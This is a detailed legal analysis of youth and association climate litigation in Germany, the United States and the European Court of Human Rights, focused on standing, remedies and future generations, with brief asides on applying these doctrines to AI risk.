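Almost everything people do causes some emissions, including heating a flat, buying clothes and travelling to work. The Basic Law protects these activities, at least through its general freedom of action. Once the carbon budget runs out, Article 20a will require the state to restrict them severely. A complainant aged 16 in 2021 would be 26 in 2031, and might then face sudden limits on how she could travel, heat her home or earn a living. She could not easily object, because the limits would by then be constitutionally justified (paras 117–120).

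The Court therefore treated the 2019 Act as already affecting her freedom. It called this an "advance interference-like effect" (para. 183) because the Act did not yet forbid her anything but had legal consequences similar to a restriction. On this view, basic rights are "intertemporal guarantees of freedom". They protect living people against present laws that make severe restrictions unavoidable later.

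Such an effect can be lawful if it is proportionate. The Court said that one generation may not use up most of the carbon budget while making a fairly small share of the cuts if that leaves the next generation with drastic cuts (para. 192). It could not tell whether the cuts after 2030 would be unbearable, since the budget might turn out to be several gigatonnes larger, but it thought the danger serious enough for parliament to take precautions now (paras 245–247).

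The Court wanted the state to take precautions by planning emission limits well in advance. If companies and households know early how little they will be able to emit in 2035, for example, they can develop and buy alternatives. A ban on petrol cars restricts freedom much less when everyone already has another way to travel. The Act did not provide such a plan. It required the government to set further limits in 2025 but didn't specify how far ahead they should extend or how large they should be. The Bundestag (the federal parliament) would count as consenting if it did nothing for six sitting weeks. The Court said that parliament had to set the amounts itself or lay down the criteria for them in a statute (paras 256–265).

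This reasoning depends on a legal limit on warming. Without one, a future parliament that had used up its carbon budget could accept more warming. The complainants would suffer from heat and floods, but nothing would oblige the state to restrict their travel or heating, so the 2019 Act would not have committed it to those restrictions. The Court insisted that the effect on future freedom was legal as well as practical (para. 187).

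The argument also needed a number, even a rough one, because nearly every government decision makes something harder later, and courts could not review all of them on that ground. With a carbon budget, the complainants could argue that one statute would use up most of a fixed amount of emissions by a particular year.

The irreversibility of climate damage helped the complainants on both standing and the merits. If Germany could cheaply remove carbon dioxide from the air, a later parliament could undo the damage, and the complainants could wait to challenge the restrictions when they came. Since no removal method was available on a large scale, a complaint in 2035 might be futile (para. 130). Applying this reasoning outside climate policy requires a counterpart to each of these elements, and it is not obvious that AI development has anything like a carbon budget.

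### The order and the new targets

The order was unanimous and fairly mild. The Court left the 55% target and the yearly limits in force, gave parliament until 31 December 2022 to legislate on the reductions from 2031 onwards, and rejected the rest of the complaints. Some summaries overstate the victory. International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)*, for example, reports that the Act violated Article 20a and the right to life, but the Court found neither violation.

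Parliament quickly did much more than the ruling required. According to University College Cork, the amended Act has been in force since 31 August 2021 and requires an emissions cut of at least 65% by 2030. It also added a target of 88% for 2040 and brought neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045. The Court had asked for something like the 2040 target, but it had not ordered the stricter 2030 target or the earlier date for neutrality. A federal election was due that September, which gave the governing parties good reason to look ambitious.

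Compliance was easier in Germany than in Colombia because the German parliament only had to pass a law, while the Colombian government had to stop people from clearing forest in places it barely controlled. Emissions may still not fall fast enough. A recent country report for Avosetta, a group of European environmental lawyers, cites an assessment that the present government's plans are not enough to meet the Act's targets.

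### What the courts have done with the doctrine since

The Constitutional Court soon limited its new doctrine. In January 2022 a chamber of three judges refused to hear complaints from young people who wanted several of Germany's federal states to pass or strengthen climate laws. The chamber said that no law gave individual states their own carbon budgets, so a state could not use up too much of one. In December 2022 a complaint about the lack of a general speed limit on German motorways failed because the complainants had not shown that this omission alone would lead to severe restrictions on their freedom later.

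After these decisions, the doctrine seems to apply only to a legislature that controls total emissions, and not to most individual policies. This follows naturally from the 2021 reasoning, because a single measure uses little of the emissions budget and parliament can make up for it elsewhere.

The Court has been more willing to use climate protection to justify restrictions. In March 2022 it largely upheld, partly on climate protection grounds, a state law that requires wind-farm developers to offer shares to nearby residents and municipalities.

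The climate ruling's reasoning may also extend to public debt. In November 2023 the Court gave its first authoritative interpretation of Germany's debt brake, the constitutional limit on government borrowing. It ruled that money borrowed under the emergency exception must be spent on that emergency. In *The Debt Brake as a Means of Intertemporally Safeguarding Freedom*, Waldhoff reads the limit as another protection of freedom over time, since heavy borrowing today narrows what later parliaments can do. The parallel with the climate case is incomplete, because a later parliament can repay debt, refinance it or let inflation reduce it. The debt ruling also cancelled €60 billion in borrowing rights that the government had moved from its pandemic budget to a climate fund, which is awkward for anyone who wants to protect future people in general.

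Other German judges have given environmental associations a role that the Constitutional Court denied them. In *Klage auf Ergänzung des Klimaschutzprogramms 2023* (2026), the Bundesverwaltungsgericht, Germany's highest administrative court, held that an association may sue to make the government add to its climate programme, and that the national targets are binding. These suits rest on statutes, so the association does not need a basic right. Other kinds of suits have had mixed results. A 2025 overview by Universität Hamburg lists dismissals of claims for more climate protection, alongside a ruling in a case against the energy company RWE that companies can in principle be liable for climate damage.

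The next important case is already before the Constitutional Court. In 2024 parliament relaxed the Act, so a sector that exceeds its yearly limit no longer automatically has to produce an emergency programme. Deutsche Umwelthilfe and several individuals have complained that this change fails to secure freedom over time, according to a list of pending cases published by the Deutscher Bundestag. In March 2025 the Bundesverwaltungsgericht put a related suit on hold until the Constitutional Court rules (*Antrag auf Beschluss eines Sofortprogramms gemäß Bundes-Klimaschutzgesetz*, 2025). That July the Constitutional Court invited comments from the SRU, the advisory council that had calculated the 6.7 gigatonnes. The Constitutional Court had apparently not ruled by the end of November 2026.

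The remaining carbon budget has shrunk since the 2021 order. In a brief of March 2026, lawyers for one group of complainants argued that the world had almost used up its budget for even a 50% chance of staying within 1.5°C (Rechtsanwälte Günther, 2026). They cited an estimate that 130 gigatonnes remained, a little over three years of emissions at the 2024 rate. This is a party's argument, but if the figures are right, they raise a problem that the order barely addressed. The Court required parliament to share the remaining budget fairly over time, but once that budget is gone, the question becomes which emissions are important enough to continue.

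On 30 November 2026 another association, BUND, announced a further complaint, with school pupils and students among the complainants. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimaschützer klagen in Karlsruhe gegen schwarz-rote Politik*, the complaint challenges three laws. One dropped a requirement that restricted new oil and gas heating, another subsidises gas power stations, and the third allows companies to capture carbon dioxide and store it underground. The government says it stands by its climate targets. After the speed-limit decision, the complainants will have to explain why these particular laws matter to their future freedom. Their best answer is probably that a gas boiler installed today may run well into the 2050s, long after the target date for climate neutrality, whereas parliament could introduce a speed limit at any time.

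### Objections to the ruling

The doctrine protects people more directly from future climate policy than from climate change. The Court found that exposing young people to more heat and flooding did not violate their rights, but that the prospect of sudden limits on their driving and heating did. This must have seemed strange to many of the complainants, who had sued because they feared the warming itself. The doctrine also appears to treat emitting carbon dioxide as a freedom worth preserving, which benefits heavy emitters more than light ones.

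The Court answers that it was trying to preserve the activities, not the emissions. People should still be able to travel and work after 2030 using emission-free alternatives, and an early plan would give those alternatives time to develop (para. 248). This is a good answer, but the reasoning still has a weak point, because parliament could remove the threat of future restrictions by abandoning the temperature limit. The Court anticipated this and said that parliament would have to justify a weaker goal under Article 20a unless new research showed that warming was less harmful than feared (para. 212). The protection of future freedom therefore depends on the strength of Article 20a. A paper by the Bundestag's research service on parliament's remaining freedom in climate policy lists a ban on such backsliding among the limits (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2026).

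Others object that the judges took over decisions that belong to parliament. The judges turned a statement of purpose in an ordinary statute into a constitutional standard and used it against the same statute. They also developed much of the winning argument themselves, since only one of the four complaints had explicitly raised the burden of later cuts as a question of freedom in general (para. 127). And they relied on a budget that they had found too uncertain to prove a breach of Article 20a.

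This last step is easier to defend than it looks, because proving that parliament has exceeded a limit requires a fairly exact figure, while a serious possibility of using up the emissions budget is enough to justify asking for a plan. The remedy was also restrained, since the Court left the 2030 target in place and let parliament decide how to divide up the later cuts. The Court's use of the statute's purpose is more debatable. It gives parliament a reason to write vaguer goals next time, although the Court would probably say that Article 20a does not allow a goal too vague to mean anything.

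German scholars disagree about the doctrine. A Verfassungsblog post, *Intertemporal Freedom in the Historic Climate Protection Ruling* (2023), ranks the decision among the Court's most important and argues that equal freedom includes a proportionate distribution of freedom over time. Behrendt (2024), in *Intertemporaler Schutz grundrechtlicher Freiheit*, finds weaknesses in the Court's concept and asks whether there can be legal obligations towards people who will hold rights only in the future.

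The unborn may also gain little from the ruling. The successful complainants were alive in 2021, and they won a more gradual path to climate neutrality. Parliament could in theory satisfy this part of the ruling by spreading the same total emissions more evenly over time, which would spare the complainants an abrupt change but would not help someone born in 2080.

Article 20a gives future people somewhat more protection. Nobody can complain directly about a breach of it, but the Court held that a law restricting basic rights is justified only if it also complies with Article 20a (paras 189–190). A living complainant whose own freedom is at stake can therefore have the Court examine whether the state has met its duty to future generations. In 2021 the Court examined this at length and decided that parliament had not breached that duty.

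This works only while the interests of the living and the unborn overlap. If a danger is as distant as the dam that fails in 200 years, no living person could show that it affects their own freedom, and an association's complaint would fail, as those of the two associations did in 2021. A state government or a quarter of the Bundestag's members could still ask the Court to review a statute without showing injury. But they are politicians who answer to present voters, and the Court gave that as its reason for not leaving Article 20a to parliament.

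## Juliana v. United States and the limits on what a court can order

Six years before the German ruling, 21 young Americans asked a federal court in Oregon for a similar order, one requiring the United States government to plan a phase-out of fossil fuels. Their case, *Juliana v. United States*, ran from 2015 to 2025 and never reached trial. The appeal judges agreed that climate change was already harming some of the plaintiffs and that the government might well be partly responsible, but they dismissed the case because they thought no federal court could provide the remedy.

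The 21 young plaintiffs were all aged 19 or younger when they sued, according to University College Cork's *Juliana v. US*. Earth Guardians, a non-profit, and a plaintiff called "Future Generations" joined them. The climate scientist James Hansen, a former director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, acted as guardian for Future Generations and for his granddaughter Sophie, one of the 21. The plaintiffs accused the government of permitting and subsidising fossil fuels for decades while knowing the danger. They wanted it to bring carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which was above 410 parts per million by 2020, down to 350 by 2100.

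*Juliana* named future generations as a plaintiff in their own name, which went further than *Oposa*, where living children spoke for their successors. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, did not decide whether such a plaintiff may sue. Its main ruling, *Juliana v. United States* (2020), mentions a "representative of future generations" once, in a list of the parties. The court did not need to say more because Article III requires only one plaintiff with a concrete injury, and it found such injuries among the 21 individual plaintiffs.

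After that, Future Generations stopped appearing among the plaintiffs. An appeal order of May 2024 refers only to twenty-one plaintiffs. *Petition for a Writ of Mandamus* (Olson, Gregory and Rodgers), the plaintiffs' request to the Supreme Court later that year, names only the young people as petitioners. The appeal rulings in *Juliana* therefore don't help either side in an argument about whether the unborn can sue in an American court.

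### Due process and the public trust

The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. The Supreme Court reads these words as protecting some fundamental rights that the Constitution does not list, such as the right to marry. The plaintiffs asked the courts to recognise another, a right to a "climate system capable of sustaining human life".

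In November 2016 Judge Ann Aiken, of the federal district court in Oregon, recognised that right and refused to dismiss the case. She limited it to climate change severe enough to kill people, shorten lives, damage property widely, threaten food supplies and dramatically alter the planet's ecosystem. She also let the plaintiffs argue that the government had endangered them by failing to regulate other people's emissions. American constitutional law mostly restrains what officials do to people. Unlike German constitutional law, it does not generally oblige them to protect people from one another, so the plaintiffs relied on an exception for dangers that officials have helped to create.

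The plaintiffs also relied on the public trust doctrine. The leading American case is *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892). Illinois had granted a railway company more than 1,000 acres of lake bed along Chicago's waterfront and later revoked the grant. The Supreme Court upheld the revocation because a state holds such land in trust for the public and cannot simply give it away. The idea of a trust suits claims about the future because a trustee who spends everything on the present beneficiaries has failed the later ones. But American courts have mostly limited the doctrine to waterways, and in 2012 the Supreme Court described it as a matter of state law, which makes it an awkward basis for suing the federal government.

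Aiken addressed both difficulties. She held that the federal government is also a trustee, and that the claim rests on the Fifth and Ninth Amendments. She did not have to decide whether the trust covers the atmosphere, because the plaintiffs also alleged damage to the sea off the coast. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit majority treated the due process right as the plaintiffs' only claim, and the dissenting judge did not rely on the trust either. A claimant has since unsuccessfully invoked the trust doctrine against OpenAI.

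The government tried repeatedly to prevent a trial, and by 2024 it had filed seven petitions for mandamus, an order from a higher court telling a lower one to do its duty. In July 2018 the Supreme Court refused to halt the case but called the breadth of the claims "striking". That November Aiken allowed an early appeal, though she maintained that a trial would be better.

### The 2020 ruling, element by element

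The appeal judges ruled against the plaintiffs in January 2020, by two votes to one. All three thought the plaintiffs had adequately shown injury. Jaime B. said that a water shortage had forced her to leave home, which separated her from relatives on the Navajo Reservation. Levi D. had evacuated his coastal house several times because of floods. The government objected that climate change affects everyone, but the judges replied that an injury can be personal however many people share it.

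Causation was harder to establish, because the plaintiffs were blaming the government for fuel that other people had burned. The judges relied on the scale of federal involvement. The United States had produced more than 25% of the world's emissions between 1850 and 2012, and about a quarter of the fossil fuels extracted in the country came from federal land and waters, where companies need the government's permission. An earlier suit had failed because it concerned only five oil refineries, whose effect on the climate was too small to detect. The *Juliana* plaintiffs were challenging fifty years of leases, permits and subsidies. The judges held only that there was a genuine dispute, for a trial to resolve, about whether these policies had caused the injuries.

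The remaining question was redressability, which in the Ninth Circuit requires that an order be substantially likely to relieve the plaintiffs' injuries and be within the court's power. The majority doubted that the plaintiffs could meet the first requirement. The plaintiffs' own experts had said that preventing disaster would take a fundamental transformation of the country's energy system, if not the industrialised world's. An order that only ended federal leases and subsidies would not stop carbon dioxide levels from rising, since many of the emissions dated from decades ago or came from other countries and private companies.

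The majority instead decided the case on the second requirement, which it was sure the plaintiffs could not meet. Any effective plan would involve decisions such as how much to spend on public transport and how quickly to adopt renewable energy, which belong to Congress and the president. The plaintiffs replied that the court could order a plan and let the politicians choose its contents. But a court would then have to decide whether the plan was good enough, and the majority expected that judges would end up supervising energy policy for decades.

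The majority also wanted a more precise legal standard. In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the Supreme Court had refused to police the drawing of election districts for party advantage because it found no workable test for when this goes too far. The majority thought the *Juliana* plaintiffs had the same problem. The plaintiffs had a goal for the atmosphere, 350 parts per million, but this did not show how a court order could achieve it.

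A year later, the German judges could assess whether parliament had planned far enough ahead without having to approve the plan itself. They could do this because they had a binding temperature limit and a carbon budget to apply, rather than the unwritten right and expert's estimate that the American judges had.

The two requirements are hard to meet together when a danger is large and has many causes. A modest order, such as a halt to new drilling leases, may do too little to help, while an order big enough to help looks like government by judges. Some supporters still saw an opening. In *Silver Linings in the 9th Circuit's Juliana Decision*, Hayes and Peltz (2020) pointed out that the majority had not called the case a political question, a holding that would have ruled out constitutional climate claims throughout the Ninth Circuit. Their hope that careful lawyers could build on the findings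 about injury and causation now looks optimistic.

### Judge Staton and the survival of the nation

Josephine Staton, a district judge sitting with the appeals court, dissented. She compared the government's conduct to shutting down the country's only defences as an asteroid headed for Earth. In a footnote she added that, for the comparison to be accurate, the government would first have to speed up the asteroid.

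Staton began with the right to vote, which the Constitution does not expressly guarantee but the Supreme Court treats as fundamental because other rights depend on it. She argued that those rights depend even more on the country's continued existence, since liberties mean little without an organised society. She found support in the preamble's reference to "Posterity" and in Abraham Lincoln's claim in 1861 that no proper government provides for its own termination. Lincoln was arguing against secession, but Staton thought the principle applied equally to physical destruction.

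She called this the perpetuity principle. It forbids only the "willful dissolution of the Republic", and it applies only when the government has helped to create an existential threat that has a point of no return. Ordinary pollution, even when it kills people, would remain a matter for politicians.

Defining the right this way changes what counts as a remedy. If the main injury is passing the point of no return, an order that only postpones it is still worth having, and every reduction in emissions matters more as that point approaches. The definition also suggests a standard for the court to apply: the amount of emissions that would do irreparable damage to the country. Staton thought scientists could try to establish that amount at trial. She responded to the concern about the burden of supervision by recalling that federal courts had spent decades desegregating schools and had ordered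 California to overhaul its prisons.

Those examples address the objection about complexity fairly well. They help less with the lack of a standard, because a judge can tell much more easily whether a school admits black pupils than whether an energy policy is cautious enough.

The majority replied that the dissolution of the Republic would injure all citizens equally, so nobody would have the particular injury that Article III requires. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier statement that it doesn't matter how many people share an injury. Each person killed in a national catastrophe would still suffer a particular injury. The majority's stronger argument was that courts have traditionally declined to enforce a guarantee against threats to the Union, whether from climate change or nuclear proliferation.

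Staton's principle suits a claim about human extinction better than anything in the majority's opinion, but it comes from a dissent and is not binding. A claimant would also have to show that the government had helped to create the danger from AI, and a failure to restrain private companies might not be enough.

### When partial help is enough

Staton's best precedent was *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). Massachusetts and other claimants had challenged the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars under the Clean Air Act. The agency argued that the claimants lacked standing, partly because other countries' emissions were growing so fast. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. It thought it was enough for standing that rules for new cars would slow the growth of emissions whatever happened elsewhere, even though they would not reverse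 global warming.

The *Juliana* majority considered that case different because Massachusetts was using a procedural right, the right to have the agency deal with a request properly. A claimant with such a right need only show some possibility that the agency will reconsider. The Supreme Court had also given Massachusetts "special solicitude" because it was a state, whereas the young plaintiffs were private individuals with a constitutional claim.

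Staton answered that the relaxed rule applies only to whether the agency would change its mind. The Supreme Court still had to consider whether lower emissions would help Massachusetts, and it said they would. Lifson, Bustos and Natasha (2020) also found the majority's argument inconsistent with the 2007 ruling. They seem to be right, and if so, an order that slows a danger can help enough to satisfy Article III.

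But the majority had dismissed the case because it found that courts lacked the power to order the remedy, and *Massachusetts* helps much less on that point. The Clean Air Act already told the EPA to regulate air pollutants from new cars if, in its judgment, they endanger public health or welfare. The Supreme Court only had to send the matter back and tell the agency to decide it on that basis, without choosing an emissions target or approving a plan. In 2009 the agency found that greenhouse gases do endanger the public.

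A statute of this kind can give a claimant a procedural right, which reduces what she has to prove about the remedy. It also gives the judge a standard that elected politicians have already chosen. Anyone who sues an American agency over a different danger would benefit from finding a statute that covers it.

### Why a declaration also failed

In February 2021, the full Ninth Circuit refused to rehear *Juliana*. The plaintiffs then dropped their request for a plan and asked for a declaration that the national energy system violated their rights. A declaration states the law without ordering anyone to do anything, so the court would have had nothing to supervise.

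Aiken let the plaintiffs amend the complaint in June 2023. She relied on *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that nominal damages, a token sum such as one dollar, can redress a completed violation of someone's rights. She reasoned that if a partial remedy like that is enough for standing, a declaration should be too.

The government petitioned for mandamus again, and on 1 May 2024 a new panel of appeal judges told Aiken to dismiss the case without allowing further amendment. Their order, which Olson and colleagues reprint, is mostly about her failure to follow the 2020 ruling, which had required her to dismiss the case. The judges also explained why *Uzuegbunam* did not help the plaintiffs. They reasoned that damages make up for a past wrong, so the payment itself is the remedy, whereas a declaration concerns the future and has to change what happens next. The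 2020 majority had already held that a declaration would not relieve these plaintiffs' injuries without further court action, which the courts had no power to take.

This reasoning gives little weight to the possibility that the government would obey. Officials usually change course when a court says they are violating the Constitution, and the 2020 majority accepted that broad relief might "goad the political branches into action". But a declaration against an entire energy system would not specify which of hundreds of policies officials should change. Even a willing government might comply in ways that did nothing about the flooding at Levi's house.

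In September 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers asked the Supreme Court to overturn the order. Olson and colleagues argued that the appeals court should not have used mandamus, because the government could have appealed in the ordinary way after a trial. The Court denied that request, and in December they filed an ordinary petition for review. They asked the Court to hold the petition until it had decided *Gutierrez v. Saenz*, which raised a similar question about declarations, but the Court refused to hear *Juliana* on 24 March 2025.

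Three months later the Court ruled that Ruben Gutierrez, a prisoner on death row in Texas, could seek a declaration about access to DNA tests even though the prosecutor might still refuse them. His case seems to differ from Juliana in scale, since he wanted to remove one obstacle to one official's decision.

The 21 young people obtained neither a trial nor a remedy in nearly ten years, and nor did Earth Guardians or Future Generations.

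### Montana and Hawaii

State courts do not have to apply Article III, and some state constitutions contain the environmental right that the federal constitution lacks. Our Children's Trust, the non-profit law firm behind *Juliana*, has done much better in state courts.

In *Held v. Montana*, 16 young people challenged a state law that barred regulators from considering greenhouse gas emissions when reviewing a project's environmental effects. Montana's constitution guarantees a right to a clean and healthful environment. The trial lasted seven days in June 2023, according to Truthdig's *Young Climate Plaintiffs Suing Trump Aren’t Giving Up, Despite Setback*. The plaintiffs described heat, floods and wildfire smoke, and climate scientists and doctors also testified. Judge Kathy Seeley struck the law down later that summer, finding that every additional ton of emissions exposes the plaintiffs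 to more harm. The Montana Supreme Court upheld her ruling in December 2024.

The constitutional right and the choice of target were both important. A judge who strikes down one law does not have to write an energy policy or supervise anything afterwards. The remedy was correspondingly small. The ruling lets regulators consider emissions but does not oblige them to refuse a permit for a coal mine. Montana's constitution also requires the state to maintain the environment for "present and future generations", but here too the unborn benefit through living plaintiffs with injuries of their own.

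The plaintiffs in Hawaii obtained more through a settlement. In *Navahine v. Hawaii Department of Transportation*, 13 young people argued that the state's transport policy violated the state constitution, which guarantees a clean and healthful environment and makes the state a trustee of natural resources for present and future generations. In June 2024, days before the trial was due to start, the state settled and promised to draw up a plan to eliminate greenhouse gas emissions from road transport and inter-island sea and air travel by 2045. It also agreed to spend at least $40 million on charging points for electric vehicles by 2030 and to set up a council of young people to advise on the plan. The state court can resolve disputes about the agreement until 2045.

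This settlement is close to what the *Juliana* plaintiffs had wanted, which was a plan with a deadline and a judge to enforce it for two decades. The governor and his officials negotiated the terms, which removed most of the objection that judges were making policy. But the case is less useful to others because a settlement creates no precedent and other governments can refuse to settle.

Aiken's 2016 ruling is a more plausible influence on both cases than her June 2023 ruling, which University College Cork credits with inspiring them. Both suits began before the 2023 ruling, the Montana one in 2020 and the Hawaiian one in 2022.

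### Lighthiser v. Trump

In May 2025, ten of the Montana plaintiffs and 12 other young people sued President Donald Trump over three executive orders that promote oil, gas and coal. They asked the judge to block the orders and stop federal agencies from carrying them out, which they called a traditional kind of injunction. They seem to have learned from *Juliana*, since they did not ask for a plan.

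According to Public Justice (2026), one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs, the orders would add 205 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2027 and 510 million by 2035. Judge Dana Christensen heard the plaintiffs and their experts over two days in September 2025. He found the evidence of harm overwhelming but "reluctantly" dismissed the case the next month.

On 2 June 2026, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit unanimously upheld the dismissal of *Lighthiser v. Trump*. The judges left open whether the plaintiffs had shown an injury, but held that they had not shown causation. The orders only tell agencies to pursue certain goals "consistent with applicable law", so an agency that approves a coal lease might have done so anyway under its existing powers. The narrower target therefore created a new problem, because the plaintiffs had to predict why officials would act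 in future, whereas the *Juliana* plaintiffs could point to fifty years of policies that had already produced emissions.

The same uncertainty ruled out the remedy, because agencies could take similar steps for other reasons even if a court blocked the orders. The appeal judges also thought the injunction would put one district court in charge of energy policy. The plaintiffs wanted to reverse staff cuts, research grant cancellations and changes to the wording of government websites, and to block expected rule changes. A judge would have to work out which of countless decisions carried out the orders, and Christensen had predicted hearings lasting for the rest of everyone's lives. The appeal judges also refused to issue a declaration, citing *Juliana* and *G.B. v. EPA*, a similar case that the Ninth Circuit had dismissed earlier in 2026.

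The full court refused to rehear the case on 10 August (Clark, 2026, *Appeals court rejects youth-led challenge of Trump energy orders*). The usual deadline for seeking Supreme Court review passed in early November, and the plaintiffs had apparently not sought it by the end of the month. They obtained a hearing and a judge's findings about the harm, but no relief.

Public Justice called the June decision the first by a federal appeals court to deny judges the power to review an unconstitutional executive order. This assumes that the orders are unconstitutional, which no court in the case decided. The lawyers also stressed that the decision is unpublished, so it does not bind later judges. That may matter little, because much of the reasoning comes from *Juliana* and *G.B.*, which are binding.

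The judges did leave another route open, saying that people who object to agency actions should normally challenge them one at a time, under the statutes Congress has passed for that purpose. Our Children's Trust objects in *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Dismisses the Case* (2026) that this forces young people to fight each measure separately while the harm grows. Challenging actions one at a time does make litigation slow and expensive, and each case can address only a small part of the danger.

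Some of the same activists are now trying this approach. Drugmand (2026), in *Youth Launch New Legal Challenge Against Trump’s EPA*, reported on 18 November that 21 young people had challenged the EPA's repeal of a rule limiting carbon pollution from power plants. They argue that the repeal is unconstitutional. If a court agreed, it could set the repeal aside, which would restore the old rule without needing a plan. The plaintiffs would still have to show that emissions from these power plants contribute enough to their own injuries, and they will probably rely on *Massachusetts v. EPA* to do so.

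## Associations that sue for present and future people

At least one of the plaintiffs in *Juliana* and *Lighthiser* needed an injury of her own. An organisation that sues for its members in an American federal court must similarly show that at least one of them could have sued alone. Some European courts are less strict and recognise association standing, which lets an organisation sue for a group's interests without proving an injury of its own, sometimes even when nobody in the group could have brought the case.

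### The Swiss women and their association

The leading example is *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). A group of older Swiss women complained that their government's weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heatwaves. The Swiss courts refused to examine the complaint, partly because they thought that the women were not particularly affected and that there was still time to prevent dangerous warming. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the complaints of the four individual women but upheld their association's. By 16 votes to one, it found that Switzerland had violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life.

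The Convention does not allow people to complain simply in the public interest. An applicant must be a "victim", someone whom the state's conduct affects directly. Climate change affects everyone to some degree, so the judges feared that the usual test would let almost anyone bring a case. They therefore set two requirements for individuals (para. 487). The applicant must be intensely exposed to the effects of climate change, and she must have a pressing need for individual protection because no reasonable measures would reduce the harm.

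The four women showed that heatwaves are especially deadly for older women, but the Court said belonging to a vulnerable group was not enough. Three of them described how they suffered in the heat and supplied medical records. The judges found no critical condition beyond what Switzerland's precautions or reasonable steps by the women could relieve (para. 533). The fourth had asthma but had never seen a doctor about the heat.

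The association had more than 2,000 members, with an average age of 73. Under paragraph 502 of the judgment, an association can bring a climate complaint if it:

- is lawfully established in the country concerned or has standing to act there;
- pursues, under its statutes, the dedicated purpose of defending the human rights of its members or other affected people in that country; and
- is genuinely qualified to represent people there who face specific threats to their lives, health or well-being from climate change.

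An association that brings a climate case to the European Court of Human Rights does not have to show that any of the people it represents would qualify as victims themselves. *Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim Status in ECHR law* (2026), an article in the Maastricht Journal of European and Comparative Law, calls this outcome paradoxical and points out that collective action isn't always available to people who need it. Darian Pavli, a judge of that court, answers in Verfassungsblog's *KlimaSeniorinnen and its Progeny* (2026) that many legal systems let a group challenge a policy's combined effect on people who are each affected only moderately, for example in consumer and competition law.

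The paradox seems smaller given what each kind of claimant can prove. A series of severe heatwaves will very probably kill some of 2,000 women in their seventies, but nobody can say in advance which ones. An individual member can prove only a modest risk to herself, while the association can show that some of its members are likely to die. The same would be true of any danger that threatens many people but no one in particular.

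But the Court tied its rule closely to climate change. It relied on treaties in which governments had already recognised the danger, and on the established role of associations in environmental cases. Pavli also defends the rule as an unusual answer to a unique problem. An association worried about AI would have to persuade the judges to extend the rule.

### What the Court said about later generations

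Under its statutes, the association acts for its members, the general public and future generations. The Court let it act for its members and other affected people in Switzerland, but not for future generations, because the Convention's legal obligations extend only to people now alive (para. 420).

The judges still considered future generations in their reasoning. Later generations will probably bear a growing burden from today's failures and cannot take part in today's decisions. This increases the risk that politicians will put short-term interests first, which in the Court's view strengthens the case for judicial review. The judges also cited this concern as a reason to let associations sue (para. 499) and to require interim emissions targets, since delay would leave later generations with a disproportionate burden (para. 549).

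The Strasbourg rule, like the German ruling of 2021, still requires that someone alive have an interest at stake. An association could not use it to challenge a dam that would fail in 200 years, because the association's members would be in no danger.

### What Switzerland had to do

The Strasbourg court gives governments little freedom over whether to aim for carbon neutrality, but a lot over how to reach it. It checks whether a state has set a date for neutrality and quantified its remaining emissions, through a carbon budget or an equivalent method. It also looks for interim targets, evidence that the state is meeting them, regular updates and timely action (para. 550). A failure on one point alone is not necessarily a violation.

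Switzerland had failed to meet several of these requirements. Its law required emissions to fall 20% below 1990 levels by 2020, but between 2013 and 2020 they averaged only about 11% below. Voters rejected a new law in a 2021 referendum, and the temporary rules that replaced it ended in 2024. A later act set targets only from 2031, leaving none for 2025 to 2030. Switzerland also had no carbon budget. Its government said there was no established method for calculating one, but the judges preferred the German Constitutional Court's reasoning on this point.

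The Swiss government also argued that its emissions were too small a share of the world's to matter. The Court replied that each state is responsible for its own share, whatever others do. A claimant only has to show that reasonable measures by the state "could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm" (para. 444), not that they would have prevented the harm. The *Juliana* plaintiffs would have found this test much easier to meet than redressability.

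The Strasbourg court let Switzerland choose its own measures rather than ordering a particular emissions cut, saying the matter was too complex for detailed instructions. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the Council of Europe, supervises Switzerland's compliance. This remedy is close to the declaration that the Ninth Circuit thought useless to the young Americans, except that a political body monitors what the government does after the ruling.

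In March 2024 the Swiss parliament had passed new rules for the years up to 2030, too late for the Court to consider them. That June both chambers declared that Switzerland had done enough and need not act further on the judgment. But in 2025 the Committee of Ministers was still asking for information about the carbon budget. The ruling has clearly put pressure on the Swiss government to explain itself, but it is harder to show that the ruling has reduced emissions.

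The dissenting judge, Tim Eicke, agreed that climate change was urgent but thought the majority had invented a right with no basis in the Convention. His concern about the limits of a court's role is more pressing because Swiss voters had rejected, in a referendum, a law that would have filled part of the gap in the country's climate legislation. The majority said that democracy cannot be reduced to following what most voters want regardless of the law. The Swiss government argued that voters had rejected only the proposed measures, not the need to cut emissions. The Court did not rely on this argument because the referendum left a gap in the law after 2020, whatever the voters had meant (para. 561).

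### Duarte Agostinho and the cases since

On the same day, the Strasbourg court rejected *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others*, in which six young Portuguese people had sued their own country and 32 others over emissions. The judges dismissed the complaint against Portugal because the six had not first used the Portuguese courts. They dismissed the rest because a state generally owes Convention duties only to people within its jurisdiction, which is mainly its territory. The court therefore did not decide whether the six were victims.

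The Court applied the same territorial limit in 2025 to two young Italians who had each sued Italy and more than 30 other states (Columbia Law School's *The ECtHR’s Climate Jurisprudence in 2025* (2026) describes both cases). The limit would be a serious obstacle in a case about AI, because many leading developers are in the United States and China, which are not parties to the Convention. A European claimant would have to complain about what her own government had failed to do.

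Individuals have not done better since 2024. Columbia Law School counts five climate rulings in 2025, and the Court did not accept any individual as a victim in them. It repeatedly complained that applicants had no medical certificates. In *Engels v. Germany*, the applicants argued that even the climate law that Germany strengthened after *Neubauer* was too weak. The judges rejected this because no applicant had a critical medical condition that ordinary precautions could not relieve. *Collective Action in Human Rights Climate Claims* (Peters, 2026) attributes the growing number of inadmissible cases largely to this strict test.

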